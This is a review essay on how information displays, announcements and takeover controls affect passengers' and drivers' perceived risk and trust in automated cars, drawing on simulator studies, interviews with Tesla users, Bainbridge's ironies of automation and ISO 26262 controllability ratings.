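Information can make an automated car seem safer or more dangerous, whether a passenger gets it before the ride, during it or after something has gone wrong. The passenger whose taxi always brakes late might worry less if a screen showed that the car had already detected the queue ahead, but she might worry more if it also showed a cyclist she hadn't noticed.

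| When she gets it | Example | Why the car might seem safer | Why it might seem more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ride | What the car can do, its limits, its crash record | She stops imagining faults it doesn't have | She learns of faults she had never thought of |
| During the ride | What it has detected, what it will do next, and why | She knows that it has detected the lorry and will brake | She notices a new hazard, or one the car has missed |
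| After a failure | The cause, and whether it could happen again | The cause was unusual | The same thing could happen whenever the sun is low |

Merat, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Design guidelines for acceptable, transparent, and safe AVs in urban environments*, describe a model with three levels of transparency: basic information, the reasons behind it and the expected outcome. A car might show that it is braking, that it is doing so because a lorry is merging, and that it will slow to 60 kilometres per hour. But a driver reading all three in heavy traffic may understand less than one who reads only the first. Merat and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a display by its "functional transparency", meaning how well people understand it without extra mental effort.

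### What an accurate display can do

Suppose a lorry is about to merge, and a driver correctly thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her car hasn't detected it. The car's screen never shows a lorry the car has missed, and it shows 98 per cent of detected lorries early enough for her to see them.

| What she sees on the screen | How often | Chance that the car has missed the lorry |
|---|---|---|
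| The lorry | 93.1% | 0% |
| An empty lane | 6.9% | 72% |

The display usually lowers her perceived risk a little and occasionally raises it a lot. Weighted by how often each happens, her perceived risk still averages 5 per cent. So if people already judge the danger correctly and read the display correctly, the display can't lower their perceived risk on average. It can lower it if they were too worried beforehand, if it gives them time to prevent an accident, or if not knowing is part of what makes them feel in danger. An experiment in which the car detects everything never shows people a lane as empty when something is in it, so it will tend to exaggerate how reassuring a display is.

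Real drivers may not notice the empty lane either. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) discusses a Tesla screen that shows the surrounding vehicles and lane markings. Drivers can easily see what the car has detected but struggle to work out what it hasn't. Carsten and Martens think this kind of display is better at building trust than at preparing drivers to intervene, and it takes their eyes off the road.

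Simpler displays can fail in a different way, by being easy to miss. In a Volvo S90 and a Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel symbol turned grey when the steering support was on but not working properly. A driver watching the road, as she should, could overlook the change and stay calm when she ought to feel less safe. A light at the edge of her vision might work better. Merat and colleagues describe a simulator study in which a four-stage ambient light showed how reliable the system currently was. Drivers with the light took over from the system better, without more mental effort.

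### Announcing the next manoeuvre

A simulator experiment in He's thesis compared several displays. Twenty-two drivers supervised a Level 2 car through merging events like those in the earlier motorway experiment, with gaps of 5 or 25 metres. Their car braked gently, braked hard or changed lane. After each event, they rated their trust and the risk from 1 to 10.

Every driver tried five versions of the car. One gave no information about the automation. The other four showed the surrounding traffic from above and reported that the car had detected a merging vehicle. Two of these also reported what the car was about to do. The reports appeared on the screen, either alone or with a voice that said, for example, "we are slowing down".

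Drivers reported the most trust and the least risk when they both saw and heard all the information. The thesis concludes that this full version reduced perceived risk, but the differences in perceived risk between the five versions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.050). The differences in trust were significant overall. Drivers trusted the full version more than the two versions that didn't announce the manoeuvre (p = 0.029 and 0.025). The thesis sets a threshold of 0.005 for pairwise comparisons, so these two differences are significant only if the software had already adjusted the p-values for multiple comparisons. The thesis reports no significant difference in trust between the full version and the version with no information.

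The voice seems to have mattered most for announcing the manoeuvre. Showing the manoeuvre only on the screen apparently did little, perhaps because drivers looked back at the road once they knew about the merging car. Nine of the 22 drivers wanted to hear about manoeuvres without also seeing a message, but only four wanted this for the surrounding traffic. No version included the spoken manoeuvre announcement by itself, so its separate effect is unknown.

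Events on the road had a far larger effect than the display. The table gives partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the size of an effect with the variation left unexplained.

| What varied | Effect on trust | Effect on perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the automation | 0.20 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Gentle braking, hard braking or lane change | 0.72 | 0.79 |
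| Gap of 5 or 25 metres | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In the most dangerous event, with a 5-metre gap and hard braking, no version made drivers feel entirely safe. In each version, between 10 and 13 of the 22 drivers pressed the brake at least once, and only in this event. They were probably right to stay worried, because an announcement doesn't lengthen the gap. The automation also never failed, so even these modest benefits were found only with announcements that were always correct.

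### Explaining behaviour that seems odd

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, studied 206 drivers online. Participants imagined two rides in an automated car, each told in three scenes with text and computer-generated pictures. In the first, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway and the automated car braked hard. In the second, the automated car slowed to 20 kilometres per hour on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees.

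Half the participants saw a display with little more than speed and navigation. The others also saw all the information the car was processing and the action it recommended. After each scene, participants chose what they would do, said whether they felt calm or anxious, and picked statements about their trust in the car. One statement was that they didn't feel safe in the car, so the trust score partly measures perceived safety.

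The fuller display increased trust and comfort only slightly. Its largest effect was on comfort when the car slowed on the empty street, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.28. This means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the fuller display would be more comfortable about 64 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. When the other car cut in on the motorway, the display made no significant difference to comfort.

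Information may help most when it tells people something they can't see for themselves, which would explain these results. Anyone could see why the car had to react on the motorway, but on the empty street only the fuller display offered a possible reason for slowing down. Once the school came into view, people with the simple display became more comfortable again, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. Perhaps a late explanation can also reassure people, though they may have relaxed only because nothing bad had happened.

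The researchers also inferred how much autonomy people would grant the car, on a scale from 0 (taking over completely) to 3 (doing something else, such as checking a phone). The fuller display significantly increased this score only on the empty street. The setting had much larger effects than the display. People granted the car more autonomy in the suburb than on the motorway, and were more comfortable there. On their first rides, a person in the suburb would be more comfortable than a person on the motorway about 81 per cent of the time.

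Participants' trust in the car was more consistent between the two rides (a correlation of 0.62) than the autonomy they granted it (0.34). Since they only read about the rides, the study can't show what they would do in a real car.

Explanations can also make people feel worse. Tanevska and colleagues describe a simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which drivers heard a message when the car was about to brake. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason, such as an obstacle ahead, and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

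In another study they describe, Ha and colleagues compared no explanation, a simple explanation and one that gave causes. When the situation seemed fairly safe, people trusted the car most if it gave causes and least if it explained nothing. When it seemed dangerous, the order reversed. People who are already frightened may have no attention to spare for causes, or the causes may give them more to worry about.

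He's thesis reports that in Koo and colleagues' study, explaining the reason for a manoeuvre increased trust but describing the manoeuvre did not, whereas in the experiment with the five displays, information about the manoeuvre seemed to matter more. The two findings may be compatible. A driver can feel her car braking without knowing why, so telling her the reason gives her new information. When she can already see a car merging, she is more likely to wonder whether her own car will brake or change lane.

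### The timing of an explanation

An early announcement gives a driver time to look up, check the danger and prepare to act. Before the experiment with the five displays, the researchers showed videos to 24 people. Fifteen trusted the car more when it gave its information four seconds before another car began to merge, and only one preferred to get it as the merge began. The experiment therefore used the early timing.

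Real cars can't always announce things that early. The experiment assumed the automated car knew the other driver's intention from the indicator or from messages between vehicles. If the other driver forgets to indicate, the announcement will come late, and if she changes her mind, it will be a false alarm. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper about when an in-car assistant should speak, notes that timing, perceived risk, correctness and driving difficulty have affected how people judge explanations.

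A system can also let people ask for explanations. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* compared assistants that explained things unprompted with one that stated only what was happening and waited for questions. Its title gives the main finding, but the researchers did not balance the order of these conditions, so earlier experience with one assistant may have affected reactions to the next. When the assistant was unreliable, drivers who didn't ask for more heard less false information, as the researchers point out, and so had fewer reasons to distrust it.

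### Warning people before the ride

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* tested the effect of information that people received before watching recorded drives. One group heard a warning that self-driving cars had 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for cars with human drivers, and more injuries per accident. These figures imply about three times as many injuries per mile, though the group also heard that the injuries were less serious. A second group heard that human error caused 94 per cent of serious crashes and that self-driving cars could remove it. A third group heard neither message.

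The information had a large effect on trust at first. People who had heard the warning trusted self-driving cars least, and those who had heard the reassurance trusted them most. Everyone then watched one drive with errors and one without, in random order, and rated the risk of each from 1 to 7.

| Information beforehand | Perceived risk without errors | Perceived risk with errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
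| None | 3.86 | 5.40 | 1.54 |
| Warning | 3.94 | 5.22 | 1.28 |
| Reassurance | 3.66 | 4.99 | 1.33 |

By this point, the information no longer had a significant effect on trust or perceived risk, while the car's errors had a large effect on both. Perceived risk differed less between the drives among people who had heard the warning than among those who had heard nothing, and the paper suggests that knowing about risks beforehand might soften the impact of errors. But the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759), and the difference between drives was about as small in the reassured group, so there is little reason to credit the warning.

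In the drive with errors, the car also failed to explain clearly why it had stopped and needed help, while in the other drive the car's display and the taxi company's app gave the passenger clear information. Some of the increase in perceived risk may therefore come from the missing explanation, but the study cannot separate this effect from that of the bad driving.

The researchers attributed 47 per cent of the errors' effect on trust to lower confidence and 18 per cent to anxiety. These figures are tentative because the confidence ratings included how secure people felt, which is close to trust itself. People also gave all their ratings after the same drive, so lower trust could just as well have reduced their confidence.

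### Why studies of prior information disagree

Information about a system can lead people to trust it too much or too little. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who had read that the automation was highly reliable trusted it more. Telling people about a system's limits may lower their trust. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* reports that, in a North American survey of people who did not own cars with driver assistance, those who understood the systems better trusted them less. In another survey, drivers who were unaware or unsure of the limits of adaptive cruise control were more willing to use it in situations it couldn't handle.

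Yet *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* cites earlier work to support the view that knowing the limits of automation improves trust. "Improves" could mean that trust rises or that it becomes more accurate, which can involve it falling. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) claims more specifically that people who know the limits beforehand lose less trust when the system makes an error. This fits the second experiment by Kraus and colleagues, in which trust did not dip significantly after a malfunction that people had been prepared for.

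Part of the disagreement comes from what people are told about the system. Praise for a system and a list of its faults can be equally detailed, but they should affect trust differently. When researchers measure trust also matters. A list of faults may lower trust on the day people read it but protect trust a month later, when one of the faults occurs. A survey of people who have never owned the system can detect only the first effect.

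Experience with a system changes what people remember about it. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study in which people read the manual for adaptive cruise control and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and was stable from the fifth. Their understanding of the system no longer included limits they had read about but never met on the road. A driver may therefore feel safer after two months partly because she has forgotten limits that still apply.

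*Effects of preliminary information about adaptive cruise control* used a design that can separate the effect of a system's description from that of later experience. Its 51 participants read one of three descriptions: a realistic one, one that left out possible failures, or one that warned of failures that never occurred. They all then drove the same 56-kilometre motorway route in a simulator three times within six weeks. The more experience matters relative to the description, the more alike the groups should be after the third drive.

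What people read or hear about a system sets their expectations, but the evidence from the road and from the emotions study suggests that a few drives can outweigh it. Designers who want drivers to remember a limit will probably have to remind them of it in the car, ideally just before it matters. Most of this evidence concerns trust rather than perceived risk.

### Does transparency work through predictability or control?

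A display could lower perceived risk directly, by showing that the car has detected a hazard. It could also lower perceived risk by making the car more predictable, because people know what it will do next, or by giving them a stronger sense of control, because they know when to step in.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the display and the means of intervention separately. They could give only some passengers a working brake, give announcements to some people in each group, and ask everyone what they expect the car to do. If announcements work through control, they should mainly reassure people who have a brake. If they work through predictability, they should reassure both groups, but only when they help people predict the car's actions. Reassurance without better predictions would suggest a direct effect.

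Neither 2025 study varied how much control participants had. Tanevska and colleagues varied the information but offered everyone the same choice of actions, and participants in the emotions study could only watch. The emotions paper names transparency, controllability and predictability as influences on perceived risk. It cites Muir's 1994 article for the idea that a highly autonomous system may seem riskier when users can't intervene in a malfunction, but neither Muir nor the emotions study measured this.

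There is little evidence so far that showing or explaining what the system does lowers perceived risk mainly by making people feel more in control. In the experiment with the five displays, announcements did not noticeably change how many drivers braked. In the online study, the fuller display hardly changed how much of the driving people wanted to keep. But neither study measured how much control people felt they had, so the displays and announcements could still have affected it.

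The evidence for predictability is somewhat better. In a study by Basantis and colleagues, described in He's thesis, back-seat passengers received different kinds of information about the ride. They trusted the car more and felt safer when a sound signalled its manoeuvres than when they had only visual information. The sound most likely helped them anticipate the car's movements, though hearing that the system was working may also have reassured them. It can't have helped by preparing them to take over, because they couldn't steer or brake from the back seat.

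## When does the feeling of control depart from real safety?

A sound that announces each manoeuvre can make a passenger in the back seat feel safer, but it does not prevent crashes. If she was too worried before, the sound makes her ride more pleasant. A driver who has to supervise the car may watch the road less closely once she feels safer, which can be dangerous. Whether a drop in perceived risk is good for safety depends on what people can do when the automation fails, and on whether they know what they can do.

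### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. Engineers automate the easy parts and leave the operator what they don't know how to automate. The operator mostly watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. When she has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so she needs more skill than usual. She may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction.

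An operator who takes over from automation in an emergency also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but she has to act before she understands what the process is doing.

Bainbridge, citing studies of vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep monitoring a system for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it, as when steering support compensates for a slowly deflating tyre until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

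Practice gives an operator both skill and the knowledge that she can take over. When the practice stops, she may still feel capable, because nothing shows her that her skill has faded until she needs it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found three decades later that the ironies remained, although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

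*Considering human/machine interactions* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf) describes a similar problem among the safety drivers who supervise automated test cars. As a car improves, its safety driver has less to do and becomes less vigilant. Engineers also fix the mistakes that safety drivers catch most easily, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones people are worst at catching.

Ordinary drivers may keep more of their skill than plant operators, since most still drive by hand in towns or on short trips. For them, not knowing what is happening around the car is probably a more serious problem than losing skill.

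### How engineers rate control

Car makers use an international standard, ISO 26262, to assess what could happen if an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. Engineers rate the severity of the harm, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and "controllability", the driver's ability to avoid the harm by reacting in time. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes four classes of controllability based on how likely a driver is to succeed, from C0 for events that drivers can generally control to C3 for those that are difficult or impossible to control.

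Suppose one fault makes lane centering pull gently towards a barrier, and 995 of 1,000 drivers steer back in time. Another fault makes it pull hard, and only 600 steer back in time. The second fault is much less controllable, even if all the drivers were equally sure beforehand that they could handle either.

The controllability rating assumes an average driver who is fit to drive and has standard training, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). From Level 3 upwards, the rating generally rises to C3 because the person in the car may be unable to take control. The car then has to be safe without their help, even if they feel capable of taking over.

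ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. For limitations, ISO (2022) has a separate standard, ISO 21448.

For Levels 4 and 5, Shinde and colleagues propose rating how reliably the car's backup system, rather than the driver, can bring the car to a safe state in time. They distinguish what the backup is designed to do from what it can do on a particular road. A car designed to pull onto the hard shoulder can't do so if a broken-down lorry is in the way. Designers, like drivers, can overestimate a means of escape that they haven't tried in bad conditions.

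Shinde and colleagues also want ratings to be based on the lower end of the plausible range of success rates. If a backup works in 20 out of 20 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The same arithmetic applies to a driver who feels confident because she has caught her car's last 20 mistakes.

### How quickly people take over

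*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The review discusses a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which the overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

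A minority of drivers take much longer than everyone else to respond, which an average doesn't show. In an experiment Li and colleagues published in 2018, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to start steering or braking, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, about one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds, and about one in six would not have responded by the end of a 5-second warning like the one in Lee's driving simulator.

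Those drivers faced no immediate danger, and people generally react faster when a situation is urgent. But drivers take over less well when they have little time, partly because they overreact. More time helps only up to a point, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

Heavy traffic also slows drivers' takeover from automation. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, where there were more vehicles they could hit.

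Drivers can take over quickly and still fail to regain control. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) describes 50 simulated test cases, and the driver could regain control in only 22 of them. In at least 10 of the other 28, the driver had taken over within 1.77 seconds. Researchers chose these cases to study misuse, so drivers on real roads probably succeed more often.

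The review by Liang and colleagues covers drivers' behavior but not their confidence. In the Delft experiment by George and colleagues, drivers who reacted more slowly reported more control, but they rated their control after the event. A better test would be to ask drivers how often they expect to avoid a collision, then count how often they do.

### Drivers who feel safe because they can take over

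Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Level 2 systems in 2022 for *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*. All had Autopilot, and 82 per cent also had Full Self-Driving Beta, which Tesla was still testing and which worked on more kinds of road. Of all the participants, 93 per cent trusted Autopilot and 42 per cent trusted Full Self-Driving Beta.

Four-fifths of participants said correctly that Autopilot did not make driving autonomous, and 90 per cent knew that they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Yet Nordhoff and Hagenzieker concluded that a correct understanding did not prevent misuse. Participants who felt safe described taking their hands off the wheel and looking at the scenery.

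One participant felt safe because "I can take over at any time". Another felt safe enough to look away from the road for a couple of minutes, during which a car at 110 kilometres per hour travels more than 3.5 kilometres. These were different people, but a single driver could easily look away because she feels able to take over, and then be unable to take over in time because she looked away.

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also used a computer to count which words occurred near each other. Words about monitoring occurred near words for feeling safe 120 times and near words for feeling unsafe 55 times. But the count can't distinguish "I feel safe because I monitor the car" from "I feel so safe that I no longer monitor it", which have opposite implications for safety.

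The participants came mostly from online interest groups, and 91 per cent were men, so they may be more enthusiastic than other owners. Nobody checked what they did on the road. The interviews therefore show how a feeling of control can lead to inattention, but not how often it does.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed 99 of the same interviews to study "meaningful human control", an idea from philosophy with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, which philosophers call tracking, and its actions must be traceable to a responsible person. Suryana and colleagues studied only tracking. If a driver wanted the car to brake gently for a stop sign and it did, they counted her reasons as tracked.

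They looked for passages about accelerating, braking, changing lane and keeping in lane. Added together, the four tasks give these totals:

| What the driver expressed | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the system | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never said they felt unsafe when the car did what they wanted. When it didn't, they still felt safe in 13 of 50 passages. Some thought the car knew better than they did. Others felt safe because they could easily correct it, including one who kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. That driver had a response ready for a specific mistake, which is a much better reason to feel safe than a general belief that taking over is easy.

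A driver whose car does what she wants on ordinary trips may not be able to control it in an emergency. Suryana and colleagues also relied on drivers' own accounts of both the car's behaviour and their feelings, so a driver who felt safe may have described the same braking more favourably than one who felt unsafe. Their study used the same interviews as Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's, so it doesn't independently support those findings.

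### Who is in charge?

A driver can also misjudge her control because she misunderstands what she must do while the automation is on. In *Who's in charge?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020) had 20 drivers spend about 90 minutes in a modified Volvo around San Francisco in rush hour. The car had a Level 2 mode and an apparent Level 4 mode, in which a test driver hidden in the back seat drove. The Level 4 mode was available only in dense traffic. It locked the steering wheel, offered apps such as YouTube, and gave drivers up to a minute to take back control.

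Before the drive, the researchers explained in writing and in person who was responsible in each mode. Afterwards, only two of the 20 participants correctly saw themselves as responsible at Level 2 and the car as responsible at Level 4. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent, but even 32 per cent would be worryingly low.

Most participants felt responsible in both modes. At Level 4, ten said this was because they were sitting in the driver's seat, and four because they could switch the system on and off. A driver who mistakenly feels responsible at Level 4 may fail to relax or may intervene unnecessarily, but she is unlikely to miss a hazard.

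The opposite mistake, at Level 2, is more dangerous. Some participants thought the steering support was so good that they didn't need to intervene, and some felt they were competing with the car for control and could let it take over. Many didn't notice the hands-on-wheel icon until they heard a warning. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers feel less responsible the more control the car seems to have.

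The evidence for this conclusion is weaker at Level 2 than the paper suggests. It reports that many participants felt they shared control with the car, but it lists only two reasons for feeling less responsible, each from one participant. The participants were also giving first impressions, and drivers might learn the difference between the modes within a week.

### Two ways of being wrong

A driver can feel safe even though she couldn't prevent a crash, or feel at risk even though the car would do better without her. The table uses invented numbers to show both errors. Each column covers 1,000 events of the same kind.

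| | Car swerves suddenly towards a barrier | Car brakes to a stop behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes she expects if she steps in | 50 | 10 |
| Actual crashes if she steps in | 700 | 40 |
| Crashes she expects if she does nothing | 1,000 | 100 |
| Actual crashes if she does nothing | 1,000 | 5 |
| Her error | She feels safe, but stepping in usually fails | She feels at risk, but is safest if she leaves the car alone |

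When the car swerves, the driver is right to grab the wheel, because this prevents 300 crashes. Her feeling of control is therefore partly justified. But she expects to prevent 950 crashes, so she makes the earlier mistake of looking away or using the system on a narrow road.

If the driver intervenes while the car is stopping by itself, a crash becomes eight times as likely. Four of the drivers in Karakaya's simulator crashed after taking over in a similar situation.

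A general warning that the car is unreliable might make the driver more careful before a swerve, but would also make her more likely to interfere with a safe stop. For her perceived risk to be calibrated in Muir's sense, she has to judge both her own ability and the car's for each kind of event.

### Should designers offer controls that reassure but add danger?

The best argument for such a control is that people who feel unsafe may choose a more dangerous way to travel. Suppose that a driverless taxi injures someone on 10 trips in every million. With a brake that passengers can operate, the figure rises to 12, because some passengers brake at the wrong moment. People who refuse the taxi drive themselves and injure someone on 30 trips in every million. If the brake raises the share of trips by taxi from 40 to 60 per cent, total injuries fall from 22 to about 19 per million trips. With these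 numbers, the brake reduces injuries if it raises the taxi's share above about 44 per cent.

Bainbridge thought that people would always play a large part in automated systems, partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without them. People can also deal with problems that designers never thought of. A passenger who sees smoke coming from under the seat, for example, has good reason to want a way to stop the car. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability even though their own solutions depend on it.

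The people who benefit from a reassuring control are not always those who bear its risks. When a nervous passenger brakes an automated taxi, a cyclist behind it who had no say in the control can be injured. The overall effect on safety also depends on whether the passengers the control attracts would otherwise have taken a train. Designers can also use the control as an excuse to leave fast failures for a person to handle. Bainbridge argued that failures within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that a process should not go ahead if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

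A reassuring control seems easiest to justify in a driverless taxi, where nothing depends on the passenger's attention. Designers can reduce the danger the control adds by giving her a button that requests a stop and letting the car choose how and where. Such a control is much harder to justify at Level 2, because a driver who feels safe may stop watching the road, and she can only control the car well if she is paying attention. Designers of these cars might do better to monitor the driver. One of Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's participants had written a whole email while driving a Tesla Model X, but couldn't do the same in a Model 3 because its cabin camera monitored the driver.

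A brake button that does nothing would avoid the danger of a passenger braking at the wrong moment, but it is hard to defend. It would mislead the passenger and leave her unable to brake in the one situation she wanted the button for.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

A designer could make people feel less safe without making them more careful. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed studies of AI systems that advise people on decisions and concluded that when people report less trust in such a system, they often don't reduce their reliance on it to match.

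The review covers only six studies, and four did not directly measure whether people changed their reliance. In one of the other two, higher risk affected stated trust more than reliance. The other was the only study to introduce AI errors deliberately, and Fike and colleagues report that reliance fell less than trust after the errors.

That last result is in some doubt. *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024) found that people relied too much on AI advice, even against their own assessment. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023), a conference abstract about what seems to be the same experiment, describes a game in which players decide whether to hand money to a partner, who may keep it all or return half. Each player gets advice only once. If the published experiment kept this design, no player could have seen the AI make a mistake and then decided whether to follow it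 again. The experiment would still be evidence of overreliance, but not of how reliance changes after an error.

Unchanged reliance can also be sensible. Under Lee and Moray's rule, people use automation when they trust it more than themselves. If a driver's trust falls from 90 to 70 and her confidence in her own driving is 60, she should leave the system on. Another 20-point drop, to 50, would make her switch it off because she would then trust herself more.

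People may also be unable to act on their doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a case study of medical software in which operators were prone to errors caused by automation even if they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they didn't trust it. A driver who rates her car as risky may likewise miss a cyclist that the car fails to detect.

Many driving studies rely on ratings, which limits what researchers can conclude from them. A new display might lower perceived risk by one point on a ten-point scale, but drivers could be watching the road more, less or just as much as before. To find out whether the display makes them safer, researchers would need to let the automation fail without warning, at least in a simulator, and record whether drivers notice in time and avoid a crash.
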